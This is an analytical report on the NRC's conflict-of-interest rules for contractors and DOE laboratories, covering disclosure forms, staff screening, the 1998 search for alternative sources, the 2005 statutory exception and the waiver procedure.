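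A conflict can also come from work that a contractor hopes to get later. In another of the NRC's examples, ABC Corp. has studied leaking steam generator tubes for the agency at one of a utility's six sites. Three months after that work ends, the utility wants to hire the firm for an identical study at a different site. The contract bars the firm from starting until a year after it finished the NRC's work, so it would have to wait nine more months. One likely purpose of the bar is to keep a contractor from going easy on a utility in the hope of being hired next. A utility that needs the analysis soon will probably hire someone else, which makes the later job much less certain. The bar covers all of the utility's sites because the utility could otherwise offer the contractor work at a different plant.

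### When unrelated work creates a conflict

The NRC's rules on unrelated work came out of a dispute over contractors at nuclear plants. In August 1991 the commissioners narrowed the conflict restrictions to individual task orders, the assignments the NRC issues under a broader contract, expecting this to attract more bidders. But they also barred a contractor working for the NRC at a plant from working for the licensee at the same site. The NRC wanted to stop contractors from marketing their services while the NRC was paying them to be on site, and to make sure they had no divided financial interests.

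Two of the NRC's major contractors complained that the new policy was too strict and would reduce competition. *NRC's Organizational Conflict of Interest Policy* (SCIENTECH, 1992), a letter sent a week before a public meeting on the subject, proposed the narrower principle that a contractor should not use its work for a regulator to generate work from the company being regulated. SCIENTECH accepted that it should not sell services to a licensee while the NRC was paying it to be at the licensee's site, or help the NRC tell a licensee what to do and then offer to help the licensee do it. But it saw no harm in doing analytical chemistry for the licensee, for example, because it did no such work for the NRC.

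The NRC made some concessions. In October 1992, Taylor asked the commissioners to allow exceptions for work in a different technical area if the contracting officer found no potential for technical bias or unfair competitive advantage. The officer would consider the relative value of the NRC's work, whether the contractor had dealt with the licensee before, whether it had heard about the job through its access to the site, and how much time its staff spent there. Two examples in the current regulation show how the officer compares contract values.

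| | Spent fuel example | Turbine example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work for the NRC | Analysis of the redesign of areas shared by twin reactors | Part of a major team inspection |
| Value of the NRC contract | $5 million over two years | $75,000 |
| Work for the utility | Moving spent fuel to a disposal site | Constructing a turbine building and installing turbines |
| Value of the utility contract | $100,000 | $100 million over five years |
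| Utility money per dollar from the NRC | 2 cents | $1,333 |
| Outcome | The firm may seek the utility's job | The NRC would not normally award its contract |

The utility's job does not overlap with the NRC's in either example, so the main difference is the money. If the utility in the turbine example paid in equal daily amounts, ABC Corp. would earn $75,000 from it in less than a day and a half. The firm would stand to lose far more by angering the utility than by disappointing the NRC. Heavy financial dependence on a regulated company can disqualify a contractor even when the two jobs are unrelated.

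SCIENTECH's principle would probably not disqualify the turbine firm, which was already working for the utility when it bid for the inspection and so had not used its NRC work to find a client. The NRC would still reject the firm because its loyalty to the utility might affect its technical judgment. Although the NRC relaxed the ban on site work, it remained concerned about financial ties, which SCIENTECH's proposal largely left out.

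The examples leave a gap between 2 cents and $1,333. The regulation sets no threshold, so a contractor that earned equal amounts from the NRC and a utility could be treated either way. The ratio also doesn't account for the contractor's size. A company with billions of dollars in sales might not care much about losing either job, while a small firm might need a $100,000 contract to stay in business.

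### Why a good reputation does not count

The NRC does not explain why it disregards a contractor's reputation for resisting temptation, but the rule is consistent with section 170A. That section requires the NRC to decide about conflicts before the work starts, when it has no report to judge and can consider only the contractor's position.

A contractor's good reputation is also weak evidence about bias of this kind. It rests partly on past reports in which nobody noticed a problem, though some of them may have had one. The firms with the strongest reputations may well have the most clients in the industry, so if the NRC made an exception for them, it could exempt many of the firms most likely to have conflicts.

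The regulation also bars an official from concluding that there is no conflict just because the NRC could identify and neutralize it later. The official must first acknowledge the conflict and then choose a remedy. Otherwise, the NRC could treat every manageable conflict as nonexistent and never record how it planned to manage it.

A firm can lose work under these rules without having done anything wrong, and SCIENTECH warned in 1992 that unnecessary restrictions would leave the agency with fewer qualified contractors. That argument is stronger in a small field, where almost everyone with practical experience has worked for a vendor or a utility.

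### The government-wide rules

SCIENTECH also told the NRC that its conflict requirements were "the most stringent" of any it had met in its work for government agencies and private companies. It praised the NRC's staff as the most thorough and fairest it dealt with in the federal government. The firm had experience with the NRC, which had been its first client in 1984 and still provided about 5 percent of its business. But the firm was asking the NRC to relax a rule, so it had reasons to flatter the agency and to stress how strict the requirements were.

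The law gives some support to SCIENTECH's view. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has its own section on organizational conflicts, but the NRC's rules take precedence wherever the two differ. According to the draft that Meyer reviewed, this is because the NRC's policy rests on a statute, while the government-wide policy was only a regulation. Unlike most agencies that buy advice, the NRC regulates some of its contractors' other clients, and the draft identifies contractors' commercial work for the regulated industry as the most frequent source of conflicts for an agency like the NRC.

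The government-wide rules have had a statutory basis since December 2022, when Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act. It called for clearer definitions, examples and standard contract clauses. The examples had to cover a consultant whose employees work simultaneously for a regulatory agency and a company that the agency regulates.

*Federal Acquisition Regulation* (DoD, GSA, and NASA, 2025) proposes rules to carry out the act. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA published it in January 2025, with comments due by March 17. The same agencies had proposed an overhaul of the conflict rules in April 2011 but withdrew it in March 2021.

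| | NRC rules for contractors | January 2025 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small purchases | Covered if they involve research, evaluation or technical support | Exempt below the limit for simplified purchasing |
| Subcontracts | Covered above $10,000, except for supplies | Exempt below the same limit, and for commercial products and services |
| Evidence of good conduct | Reputation is irrelevant to whether a conflict exists | Bidders disclose the professional standards and procedures they follow |
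| A conflict that contract conditions can't avoid | The NRC must find that the contract serves the national interest, and mitigate the conflict | An official may accept the risk of biased advice, or the agency may grant a waiver |

The option to accept a risk is the biggest change from existing practice. According to the proposal, case law requires a contracting officer to decide that a conflict has been adequately mitigated. The proposal would let the officer accept the risk of biased advice if it is manageable and the expected benefit of hiring the contractor outweighs it. The officer should still use other methods, particularly mitigation, but would no longer have to reduce the conflict to an acceptable level.

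This approach lets officials openly accept a small risk, so they have less reason to pretend that a conflict doesn't exist. It also lets an agency weigh a conflict against the drawbacks of using a less capable contractor. But the benefit of hiring an expert is obvious at the time of the award, while the harm from a biased report may not appear for years, and no one may ever trace it to the contractor. For the NRC, that harm could include approving an unsafe design.

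Congress also told the agencies to let officials consider the professional standards and procedures a contractor follows to prevent conflicts. A written procedure is better evidence than a reputation because someone can check whether the contractor follows it. But a procedure doesn't change who the contractor's clients are. In the NRC's two-division example, the company would still have a conflict even if it strictly separated AD and BC.

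Because DoD, GSA, and NASA class consulting as a commercial service, the exemption for subcontracts means the new clauses would generally not apply to consultants hired by the main contractor. The NRC's rules, by contrast, require a consultant on an $11,000 subcontract to submit a statement.

The three agencies expected their rules to replace many of the conflict rules individual agencies had written. That would be harder at the NRC, because changing a government-wide regulation does not repeal section 170A. The NRC would still have to find that a conflict was unlikely or had been avoided, or use one of the exceptions Congress provided.

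### Agreements with other agencies

The NRC's conflict regulation leaves agreements with other government agencies to "separate procedures". In the current text, the exemption lacks a verb, apparently because of a drafting error. The older version, attached to the contract with Risk Management Associates, has the complete sentence, which lists agreements with other agencies among the arrangements the rule does not cover.

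The exemption covers the NRC's orders to the national laboratories because the NRC places them through agreements with DOE. The regulation treats ABC Corp.'s two divisions as one company, but it doesn't settle whether a laboratory, its operator and the operator's sister companies count as one organization. The comparison of contract values doesn't apply either, but if it did, it would count against the laboratories whenever DOE was backing the reactor under review. In fiscal 2025, Sandia received about $39 in DOE research money for every dollar from the group of smaller funders that includes the NRC, and Pacific Northwest received about $47.

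The exemption leaves section 170A in force, and that section applies to any "contract, agreement, or other arrangement" for the kinds of work it covers. Congress evidently thought this included arrangements with the laboratories, since otherwise it would not have needed to create an exception for DOE and its operators in 2005. So the NRC probably still has to obtain disclosures and make a finding before it orders work from a laboratory, but its acquisition regulation provides no examples, deadlines or penalties for those orders.

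## How the NRC screens a laboratory for conflicts

The NRC fills that gap with two documents. In a memorandum of understanding, DOE accepts that laboratory work for the NRC must meet the NRC's conflict-of-interest standards. The 2017 version of Management Directive 11.7 sets out how NRC staff should check compliance.

### The memoranda of 1978 and 1998

The first memorandum dates from February 24, 1978, more than eight months before Congress added section 170A to the Atomic Energy Act, so any conflict requirements it contained could not have been based on that section. A later agreement between the NRC and DOE describes the memorandum as an overall management policy for research programs and related work.

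The agencies replaced it two decades later with a new memorandum, which NRC chairman Shirley Jackson signed on October 15, 1998, and Energy Secretary Bill Richardson signed on November 24. According to an NRC catalogue entry, the draft incorporated DOE's revisions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General described the conflict provision as "amended", so an earlier version of the memorandum probably had one too.

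The NRC's standard terms for laboratory work repeat part of that provision. They appear, for example, in *Nuclear Data Assessment for Advanced Reactors* (2019), an NRC agreement with Oak Ridge. DOE recognizes that section 170A requires disclosures to the NRC about potential conflicts when the NRC obtains technical, consulting, research and other support, and that NRC work at DOE laboratories must satisfy the NRC's conflict standards.

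These acknowledgments would make it hard for DOE to argue that its laboratories are exempt because they belong to the government. But neither commits DOE to share a laboratory's client list or to consult the NRC before approving a vendor's project.

Under the directive, the NRC makes the final decision about conflicts in the work it places, so DOE can't overrule it by insisting that a laboratory is impartial enough. The NRC's authority covers only its own orders. It can refuse to hire a laboratory that works for a vendor, but it can't make the laboratory drop the vendor.

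When the NRC and DOE signed the 1998 memorandum, they had reason to expect more conflicts because the NRC might take over the regulation of DOE's own facilities. An NRC staff paper (1999) listed 28 technical areas in which the laboratories would then have potential conflicts. The commissioners decided to keep using the existing conflict procedures and waiver process, according to their vote sheets (NRC, 1999).

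### What a laboratory must disclose

The directive's steps are easier to follow with an invented case. A vendor called Northbank is seeking NRC approval for a reactor cooled by molten salt. NRC staff want to check Northbank's estimate of how fast the salt will corrode the reactor's steel vessel. They choose Ridgeway, a DOE laboratory with equipment for circulating hot salt over metal samples, and expect to pay it $900,000 over two years. Ridgeway has four ties to the subject:

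- It is one year into a three-year joint project with Northbank to test the same steel, and Northbank is contributing $2 million.
- DOE pays it to study corrosion in molten-salt reactors generally.
- Eight years ago, its engineers wrote the corrosion model that Northbank uses in its application.
- A sister company of Ridgeway's operator is helping Northbank prepare the application.

The NRC sends Ridgeway a request for proposals that contains a conflict clause. The directive requires this clause in every request to a laboratory, every resulting agreement and every expansion of an existing job. The requirement includes individual orders under a broader agreement, so a laboratory has to check for conflicts again whenever the NRC gives it a new task. The clause also covers any contractor, subcontractor or consultant the laboratory hires for the work. The directive sets no minimum value for these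 contracts, unlike the $10,000 threshold for companies' subcontracts.

Under the clause, Ridgeway must review its current work, its planned work, and its past work, usually from the previous five years. It must disclose any work that is similar to the job for the NRC or in the same technical area. This includes work for DOE, so Ridgeway must disclose its general corrosion research as well as the joint project with Northbank.

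A technical area can be very broad. The Oak Ridge agreement, worth up to $418,000, was for a study of gaps in the nuclear data that engineers use to predict how a reactor will behave. The study covered fast, high-temperature gas and molten-salt reactors, so almost any recent work at Oak Ridge on the physics of those reactors would have been in the same technical area. Vendors of advanced designs were already in early talks with the NRC.

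Under the directive, Ridgeway should give the scope, dates and financial impact of each related project, and name someone on its own side of the agreement who knows about the work. The regulation for companies doesn't list price among the details to disclose, but companies are supposed to name a contact at the client. An NRC officer who wanted to check Ridgeway's account of the joint project would have to find a contact at Northbank separately.

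The laboratory answers on a standard form in its proposal. In Part A, it either lists relationships that may create a potential conflict or declares that "to the best of its knowledge and belief" it has no work in the same or a similar technical area and knows of none that would create a potential conflict. A laboratory that lists relationships must also complete Part B, whose five questions match the five situations that companies must disclose.

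Many laboratories won't fit either statement well. The NRC often hires a laboratory for what it learned on earlier projects, so the laboratory can't truthfully declare that it has done no related work. But it may consider that work harmless and so have no potential conflict to list. It might then choose the second statement, even though half of that statement would be false. The directive is stricter, since it requires the laboratory to disclose all similar work and leaves the NRC to judge whether it matters.

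The choice matters because some of the most useful questions are in Part B. One is whether the laboratory will have to evaluate its own products. That question has no time limit, so it would cover Ridgeway's corrosion model, which is too old for the usual five-year review. Part B is also the only part that mentions affiliates, which the form defines as organizations under common control. The operator's sister company would meet that definition. If Ridgeway had no recent corrosion work of its own, it might choose the second statement and never reach the questions about the model or the sister company.

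The NRC (2012) terms for laboratory work contained an earlier version of the form, which covered only the laboratory. By 2019, the laboratory also had to provide the statement for every subcontractor it proposed to use.

The terms cover employees' personal interests separately. For example, an employee with a significant financial interest in Northbank may not evaluate Northbank's technical work. The operator must tell its employees to disclose such interests, and undecided cases go to the operator rather than to the NRC.

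### How NRC staff check the answer

The NRC's contracting officer and project officer screen the proposal. The project officer, formally the "contracting officer's representative", is a technical specialist from the office that wants the work. The two officers must analyze what the laboratory has disclosed and also look for information elsewhere.

The directive suggests several places to look:

- the laboratory's lead researcher and DOE's contracting officer;
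- NRC colleagues who work in the same technical area or on the same reactor design;
- information that the contracting office has compiled on the laboratory's current projects;
- the laboratory's website, published studies, and talks at professional meetings.

The most useful of these sources is probably the NRC staff reviewing the vendor's application, because they can see which tests and models it relies on. One of them might recognize Ridgeway's model even if Ridgeway had never mentioned it. The lead researcher knows the laboratory's projects well but probably wants the NRC's money. DOE's contracting officer may have approved the vendor's project, but under DOE's 2026 order the operator can accept some low-risk projects itself. The directive's list of sources is open-ended, but it doesn't mention the vendor, which knows which laboratories it has worked with.

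The project officer must then decide whether the laboratory has conflicting roles that might bias its judgment on the NRC's work. If the officer finds none, they record that in the evaluation of the proposal. They must show that they analyzed the disclosed projects thoroughly and explain why those projects don't create a potential or actual conflict.

Ridgeway would clearly have a conflict of interest. The laboratory would be checking its own model and some of its own test results. Its partner, whose application depends on the outcome, is also contributing more than twice as much as the NRC would pay.

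The project officer discusses the potential conflict with managers and notifies the contracting officer. The contracting officer then calls a meeting with everyone who needs to be involved, including the NRC's lawyers. They decide whether the conflict is real and, if so, whether to eliminate it, mitigate it or consider a waiver. The laboratory generally gets a chance to eliminate the conflict before the NRC makes its final decision.

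### Four ways to eliminate a conflict

The directive lists four actions the NRC can take. The NRC can ask the laboratory to transfer the conflicting work to another facility or to give it up. It can move all or part of its own project to another DOE laboratory. If the problem is serious enough, it can stop the work until someone resolves the problem.

The first two actions need the laboratory's cooperation. The NRC has no say in the vendor's contract, and as a minor customer it has little to offer in return. Ridgeway would have to give up what remains of a $2 million project for a $900,000 order. Even if Ridgeway agreed, it would still have a conflict, because its engineers have already written Northbank's model and produced a year of test results.

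A stop-work order wouldn't help either, because the NRC's project hasn't begun. Such an order is more useful when a conflict comes to light during a project, because it prevents the laboratory from producing more questionable advice while the NRC decides what to do. The NRC still has to choose another remedy afterward.

The remaining option is to move the project to another laboratory. Suppose a second laboratory has no ties to Northbank but needs five months to set up the equipment. The NRC would probably accept the delay and send the job there. It could still pay Ridgeway for a part that didn't involve judging Northbank's estimate, such as measuring basic properties of the salt. If no other laboratory could do the essential work, the office that wanted the work could request a waiver.

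The directive does not match these remedies to its own four examples of impaired objectivity. The table gives a likely answer for each.

| The laboratory's conflict | Would moving or dropping its other work help? | Would using another DOE laboratory help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It would review an accident code that it wrote | No, because the code is already written | Yes, if the second laboratory had no part in the code |
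| It would help inspect maintenance at ten plants while developing a maintenance program for the industry | Partly; its inspectors might still favor methods they had helped develop | Yes |
| It would review the control systems of a reactor that it has submitted for NRC approval | Only partly; even if it withdrew the application, it would have a history with the design | Yes, unless DOE is also backing the reactor |
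| It would analyze sodium fires while other work there supports design changes to prevent them | Partly, if the work is at an early stage | Less so if DOE is paying for the design changes |

The third example is the most extreme because the laboratory is itself an applicant, so the NRC would be asking it to help decide whether to approve its own reactor. The conflict is also easy to discover, since the NRC has the laboratory's application.

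The sodium example is harder to resolve because the directive allows that DOE, rather than the laboratory, may be funding the design changes, and a second DOE laboratory would depend on the same funder. None of the four actions removes that tie unless the NRC takes the work outside DOE, and the list does not include using a commercial firm or the NRC's own research center in Texas. The directive does require staff to consider those alternatives earlier, when they choose who should do the work, and again if they request a waiver.

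### Conflicts that arise after the work starts

The project officer must also watch for conflicts during the project and follow the same procedure if one appears. A project officer who discovers a violation of the conflict rules must notify the contracting officer and the inspector general, who investigates reported violations.

The conflict section of the standard terms requires a laboratory to make a disclosure when it submits its proposal. The disclosure covers planned work, but the section contains no instruction to report clients the laboratory takes on later. A company working for the NRC, by contrast, needs written approval before accepting a job that might create a conflict. NRC agreements with laboratories can last five years, so a vendor could become a client long after the laboratory made its disclosure.

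The NRC receives regular reports from the laboratories. The Oak Ridge agreement required the laboratory to send a monthly report on its progress, spending, staff hours, problems and travel plans, and to notify the NRC immediately if a key specialist was likely to be unavailable for more than 30 working days. If Ridgeway moved its best corrosion engineer to Northbank's project, the NRC might therefore learn that the engineer was unavailable without learning who the new client was. Adding new clients in the same technical area to the monthly report would be a small change.

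### Where the screening is weakest

The NRC's screening depends heavily on what the laboratory reports about itself. A large laboratory may not know about all of its own work, let alone that of its operator's sister companies. Diversified companies told the NRC about the same problem in the early 1990s. The form requires only the laboratory's best knowledge and belief, so the person who completes it could miss a project in another division without knowingly making a false statement.

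The laboratory also has a reason to interpret the questions narrowly, because it may lose the NRC's order if it discloses everything. The NRC's requirement for a thorough written analysis is a good safeguard against staff who approve a disclosed conflict without scrutiny. It is much less effective when the laboratory doesn't disclose a conflict, since the officer may have nothing to analyze.

There is no rival bidder to notice an omission from the laboratory's disclosures, and outsiders would struggle to check its answers. The Oak Ridge agreement includes a blank disclosure form. The completed form belongs in the laboratory's proposal, which is not one of the two attachments the agreement lists. A reactor vendor reading the agreement could not tell whether Oak Ridge had disclosed work for that vendor's competitors.

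Such a vendor might have a legitimate complaint, because a laboratory that helps one developer could be too harsh on a rival's design as well as too lenient on its client's. The directive has no step for asking applicants whether they object to the NRC's choice of laboratory. Asking could cause delays, and applicants might object to reviewers just for being demanding. But applicants have a strong incentive to look for conflicts, so they could tell the NRC about some that the laboratory left out.

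The project officer is also in an awkward position. This officer describes the work, estimates its cost and prepares the written justification for using a DOE laboratory, and is then the first to judge whether the laboratory has a conflict. Finding one could mean starting again, and the officer is responsible for finishing the project on time. The head of the program office must also ensure that the work creates no conflict, but that office needs the results.

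It makes practical sense to involve the project officer because someone has to judge whether tests on one kind of steel bear on the safety of another, and a contracting specialist probably can't. The more important question is who should make the decision once the technical facts are clear.

The NRC has moved the decision about whether a laboratory has a conflict from the project officer to the contracting officer. In 2010 the inspector general found that program offices handled their own laboratory agreements with little involvement from the rest of the agency. Under the previous directive (NRC, 2012), the heads of those offices could still sign laboratory orders, and the project officer proposed a decision about conflicts for the lawyers to review. Since 2017, contracting officers have awarded the orders and proposed the decisions that the lawyers review.

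This puts someone with less stake in the project between the laboratory and the award. But the contracting officer still relies on the project officer to explain which work is similar and why it matters, and the directive requires the meeting with lawyers only after someone identifies a potential conflict. If the project officer wrongly concludes that there is no conflict and the contracting officer doesn't notice, the mistake goes into the agreement file. The contracting division or the inspector general may then find it only if they audit that file.

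## Waivers and other sources when a laboratory has a conflict

If the NRC finds a conflict that a laboratory can't or won't remove, the agency has to hire someone else, use the laboratory under a waiver, or go without the work. The choice depends mostly on who else has the skills and equipment. The NRC assessed this for each field in 1998, when it thought it might lose the DOE laboratories for much of its technical work.

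### The 1998 search for other sources

The concern arose from a plan to make the NRC the safety regulator of DOE's nuclear sites. DOE regulated those sites itself, and an outside advisory committee had concluded that self-regulation had failed. On December 20, 1996, DOE announced that it would ask Congress to transfer the job, according to NRC chairman Shirley Jackson's remarks at a meeting about the plan. The two agencies agreed on a pilot program in November 1997. If the plan went ahead, the laboratories would have a stake in much of the advice they gave. For example, a Sandia study of fire safety might lead to rules that Sandia's own buildings would have to meet.

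In SECY-98-003, a January 1998 paper, NRC staff promised to find out whether companies and universities could take over the laboratories' work. Travers reported the results to the commissioners thirteen months later. For each office that might lose laboratory support, the staff had set up a team of a lawyer, a technical expert and a representative of the administration office. The teams reviewed the offices' projects and identified 28 technical areas in which the laboratories would have a potential conflict if the NRC regulated DOE.

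The NRC advertised the 28 areas three times in August and September 1998 in *Commerce Business Daily*, where the government announced its contracts at the time. It also e-mailed university nuclear departments. It received 215 statements of capability from 72 companies and universities, and the teams assessed each one for technical ability and conflicts of interest.

Outside sources were found in 24 of the 28 areas, all except fuel behavior, radiation damage, fire protection, and the technical basis for digital instruments and controls. In 23 of those 24 areas, at least some of the companies and universities had potential conflicts of their own, and in seven, every viable source did. In the other 17, the NRC could have replaced a laboratory with a source that had no apparent conflict.

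The NRC's research office was responsible for 17 of the 28 areas, and its staff assessed 98 statements in them. They judged 36 viable, of which only 16 came from sources with no possible conflict. The table lists the nine research areas where the office found no such source.

| Research area | Firms assessed | Viable firms | Obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital instruments and controls | 2 | 0 | Neither showed research experience |
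| Fire protection and safety | 7 | 0 | Experience mainly in design and non-research studies |
| Radiation damage | 5 | 0 | No facilities for testing irradiated materials |
| Fuel behavior | 5 | 0 | The one qualified firm did similar work for licensees |
| Environmentally assisted cracking | 3 | 2 | Both had possible conflicts, and neither could test highly irradiated materials |
| Electrical engineering | 4 | 2 | Both had possible conflicts |
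| Lower head integrity (the bottom of the reactor vessel) | 3 | 2 | Both had possible conflicts |
| Mechanical engineering | 8 | 1 | Past and current work for the regulated industry |
| Steam generator integrity | 3 | 1 | Past work for the regulated industry |

Judging by the staff's summaries, the other two areas where every viable source had a potential conflict were criticality safety (preventing accidental chain reactions) and the construction of large fuel cycle facilities. All the firms that offered help with criticality safety had worked extensively at DOE nuclear sites.

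Replacing a laboratory was nearly as difficult in reactor licensing and inspection. The staff identified 12 commercial sources with at least some relevant expertise, but the best of them had worked extensively for licensees or for DOE. The staff thought the NRC would most likely be unable to find a replacement that had no conflict. This is also the area closest to decisions about individual reactors, where biased advice could do the most direct harm.

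Outside firms, like the laboratories, tend to gain their expertise by working for clients with a stake in the subject. The NRC could escape DOE's influence by hiring these firms instead of the laboratories, but it would often have to accept one that depended on the industry.

The staff were also inconsistent about whether a conflict made a company not viable. In fuel behavior, they excluded a technically qualified company because it was doing similar work for licensees. In mechanical engineering, they counted a company as viable although it too had current work for the regulated industry. Counting both companies would have raised the reported number of areas with outside sources to 25, and excluding both would have lowered it to 23.

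### How far to trust the results

The study could have missed good sources because the staff assessed only those that responded. For example, five firms showed that they could evaluate radiation safety, but none showed that it could do radiation safety inspections, although both jobs take the same expertise. The staff found this puzzling and expected a more specific notice to attract qualified inspectors. They also expected that a closer look at some of the potential conflicts would show that they did not exist or that the NRC could avoid them.

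However, the statements came from firms that wanted the NRC's business. In two areas, most of the firms had fewer than 100 employees, and the staff worried that a single NRC project might occupy an entire company. Only one of the 11 firms that responded on decommissioning and waste disposal met all seven of the staff's technical criteria. For environmental reviews, the NRC had enough qualified firms, but none matched the depth of expertise at some laboratories.

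The study also covered only part of the problem. Travers expected more conflicts for two reasons, the regulation of DOE and the laboratories' growing commercial business, but the teams chose the 28 areas because of the first. They set aside some reviews of commercial license applications because those had nothing to do with regulating DOE, although a laboratory that works for the applicant would still have a conflict in such a review. They also dropped nuclear material accounting, threat assessment and uranium enrichment after deciding that regulating DOE was unlikely to create conflicts there. SECY-98-003 had named these as fields where it would be very difficult to find another skilled contractor without a conflict. If a laboratory's commercial work created a conflict in one of them, the NRC might have no other suitable contractor.

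Travers suggested that the NRC could make better use of the available firms by signing master contracts with several in each field and then giving each task to a firm with no conflict on it. The NRC would not have to hold a new competition for each task, and losing firms could not protest. The arrangement would help even in some fields where every firm had a conflict, because the conflicts might involve different clients. A firm that works for one utility could review another utility's plant. The arrangement would help less with general research, because the results can affect every plant in the country and almost any industry client would have a stake in them.

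### The commissioners' votes

Travers proposed to keep the existing procedures and use waivers where the NRC could find no better solution, but warned that this could mean many more waivers than in the past. If conflicts kept recurring in one area, the staff might ask for a class waiver covering all the work in it. That would save time, but it fits poorly with the NRC acquisition regulation, which allows waivers "in specific cases". An official who waives the rules for a whole area can't know which vendor a laboratory will be working for two years later.

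All five commissioners approved the plan in April 1999, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), but three of them were uneasy about relying on waivers. Greta Dicus thought that frequent waivers could damage the credibility of the conflict policy and make it look as if DOE faced a lower standard. She approved the plan on the condition that the staff track waivers and, if the number rose noticeably, promptly tell the commissioners and propose a change in the law. Nils Diaz and Jeffrey Merrifield agreed with her, and Merrifield added that legislation might be more prudent. Edward McGaffigan approved the plan without comment.

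Jackson also approved it but raised a different problem, that DOE might take ownership of the spent fuel stored at reactor sites. Jackson wanted the staff to be ready to expand the NRC's own research center in Texas to deal with this.

Dicus had a point about credibility. If an agency constantly makes exceptions to a rule, its staff may come to treat them as a formality. But a rising number of waivers is also useful, because it shows that the agency is running out of independent advice. If Congress relaxes the rule instead, the number may fall even though the laboratories' conflicts haven't changed.

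The main event the study was meant to prepare for did not happen. In late 1998, congressional negotiators told DOE not to start any more pilots without the NRC, the federal workplace safety agency, and the relevant state and local bodies. They also complained that the pilot at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had left many issues between these bodies unresolved. The NRC (1998) reported that these conditions had significantly affected the pilots' progress. DOE still authorizes the reactors at its own sites. The laboratories' commercial work, Travers's other concern, has continued.

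### How Congress relaxed the rule in 2005

Dicus, Diaz and Merrifield had discussed a change in the law based on a 1998 proposal from the NRC's general counsel. As Diaz described it, the NRC would still evaluate conflicts when it placed work with a DOE laboratory but would have more flexibility in dealing with them. Six years after the vote, Congress added an exception to section 170A that fits this description.

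The explanation for it appears in a report on a different bill, S. 858, which Senator George Voinovich introduced in April 2005 and which mainly concerned the fees that the NRC collects from its licensees. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Fees Reauthorization Act of 2005* (2005) explains the bill's section on conflicts in two sentences. According to the committee, the section would let the NRC use specialized expertise at DOE or a contractor despite a conflict, but only with adequate justification. The committee intended this for extraordinary circumstances, when the NRC needed expertise that did not exist outside the DOE laboratories.

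Diaz, by then the NRC's chairman, testified at a hearing that covered the bill, as did McGaffigan and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the nuclear industry. The committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 8 and published its report on July 1. Congress enacted the exception on August 8 as section 639 of the much larger Energy Policy Act of 2005.

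The statute requires only "adequate justification" and does not contain the words "extraordinary circumstances". A court might consider the committee's explanation, but it would probably give more weight to the statute's text. The phrase has practical force mainly because the NRC copied it into Management Directive 11.7. The 2012 version of the directive attributes the phrase to the legislative history and lists the Senate report among its references (NRC, 2012). The NRC could remove the phrase from the directive without asking Congress.

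### Three standards for a waiver

The 2005 exception joined two older standards, one in the original section 170A and one in the acquisition regulation. The statute's wording comes from the US Code, and the regulation's from the NRC's *Contractor Qualifications* (1999).

| | 1978 statute | Acquisition regulation | 2005 exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who it covers | Anyone who does covered work for the NRC | Companies and other contractors, but not government agencies | DOE and the operators of its facilities |
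| What the NRC must find about the conflict | Contract conditions can't avoid it | Contract terms or technical review can neutralize it | No one can mitigate it |
| Why the NRC may proceed | Doing so is in the best interests of the United States | The same, and the work is vital to the NRC's program | Adequate justification exists |
| Must the NRC rule out other sources? | Not expressly | Yes | Not expressly |
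| Must the NRC mitigate the conflict? | Yes | Yes | No |

The regulation is the strictest. In one of its examples, the NRC wants help revising its guidance on protecting workers from breathing in radioactive material. The fictional ABC Corp. is the only technically acceptable bidder, but it has done substantial work for utilities, including writing and running the programs they use to comply with the rules, and expects to do more. A waiver may be justified because the work is vital and no reasonable alternative exists. The NRC must then document the waiver fully and pay particular attention to safeguards against bias. The NRC could also seek a waiver in the earlier example of ABC Corp.'s AD and BC divisions if it had no reasonable alternative.

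The regulation bars the NRC from granting a company a waiver if it can't neutralize the company's conflict, but the 2005 exception applies when the NRC can't mitigate a laboratory's conflict. A laboratory could therefore get work in a situation where the NRC would have to turn a company away.

The exception also gives an NRC office in a hurry a reason to conclude that nothing can be done about a laboratory's conflict. If review by outside experts would accomplish nothing, the NRC needs only adequate justification. If the review would reduce the conflict somewhat, the exception seems not to apply, because the NRC can mitigate the conflict. The agency would then have to use the 1978 standard, show that the work serves the national interest, and arrange the review.

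There is still a reasonable case for the exception. If the only facility that can test a certain irradiated steel belongs to a laboratory with a conflict, the NRC may have to choose between imperfect data and none. NRC staff who know which result the laboratory is likely to favor can check its assumptions and allow for some error, but this requires a fairly good understanding of the subject, which they often lack.

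### How the NRC approves a laboratory waiver

The waiver procedure in Management Directive 11.7 is stricter than the 2005 exception and restores some of the regulation's conditions. In the 2017 version, the NRC limits waivers to extraordinary circumstances in which the required expertise does not exist elsewhere. If a conflict remains after the elimination steps and the office that wants the work still prefers the laboratory, the office must consult the acquisition division and the NRC's lawyers about five matters:

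- why the laboratory would have a conflict;
- whether the results might be biased because the laboratory does related work for industry or would be reviewing its own work or an affiliate's;
- what contract terms or technical checks could reduce the effect of the conflict;
- why the work is vital to the NRC;
- which other sources the office considered, and why they would not do.

If anyone doubts that the office has looked hard enough for other sources, the contracting officer publishes a notice seeking them, much as the NRC did in 1998. The 1998 notice apparently failed to attract qualified radiation inspectors, which suggests that the wording of such notices matters.

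The office then writes a formal request. The contracting officer, the agency's competition advocate (who promotes competitive purchasing), the lawyers and a deputy executive director must agree to it. The office's director signs the request and sends it to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official, who decides.

The executive director must tell the commissioners about a waiver request within five working days of receiving it, and again after deciding whether to approve it. The commissioners do not vote on it. If the executive director approves the waiver, the NRC must place the justification and the approval in ADAMS, its electronic document system, as far as disclosure laws allow. If the executive director refuses, a new project can't start. If the project is already under way, the contracting officer must end the part that creates the conflict as quickly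 as possible.

Under these steps, an office that wants a particular laboratory must go through several people before a final decision is made. The lawyers and the competition advocate have the least reason to favor the project. The executive director is less independent because the job covers all of the agency's operations, including the offices that need the work.

The NRC publishes only approved waivers, so outsiders can't see how often the executive director refuses a request or how often an office gives up before making one. The procedure also doesn't require the NRC to publish anything when its staff decide that a laboratory has no conflict or that they have avoided one. A small number of waivers could mean that conflicts are rare, that the NRC usually finds another source, or that its staff overlook conflicts.

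### What could reduce a laboratory's conflict

The directive's one example of a technical check is a peer review of the results by an independent third party with no conflict. The directive also recommends asking the laboratory for a mitigation plan if the laboratory can do anything itself to mitigate the conflict. Someone with the authority to commit the laboratory must sign and date the plan.

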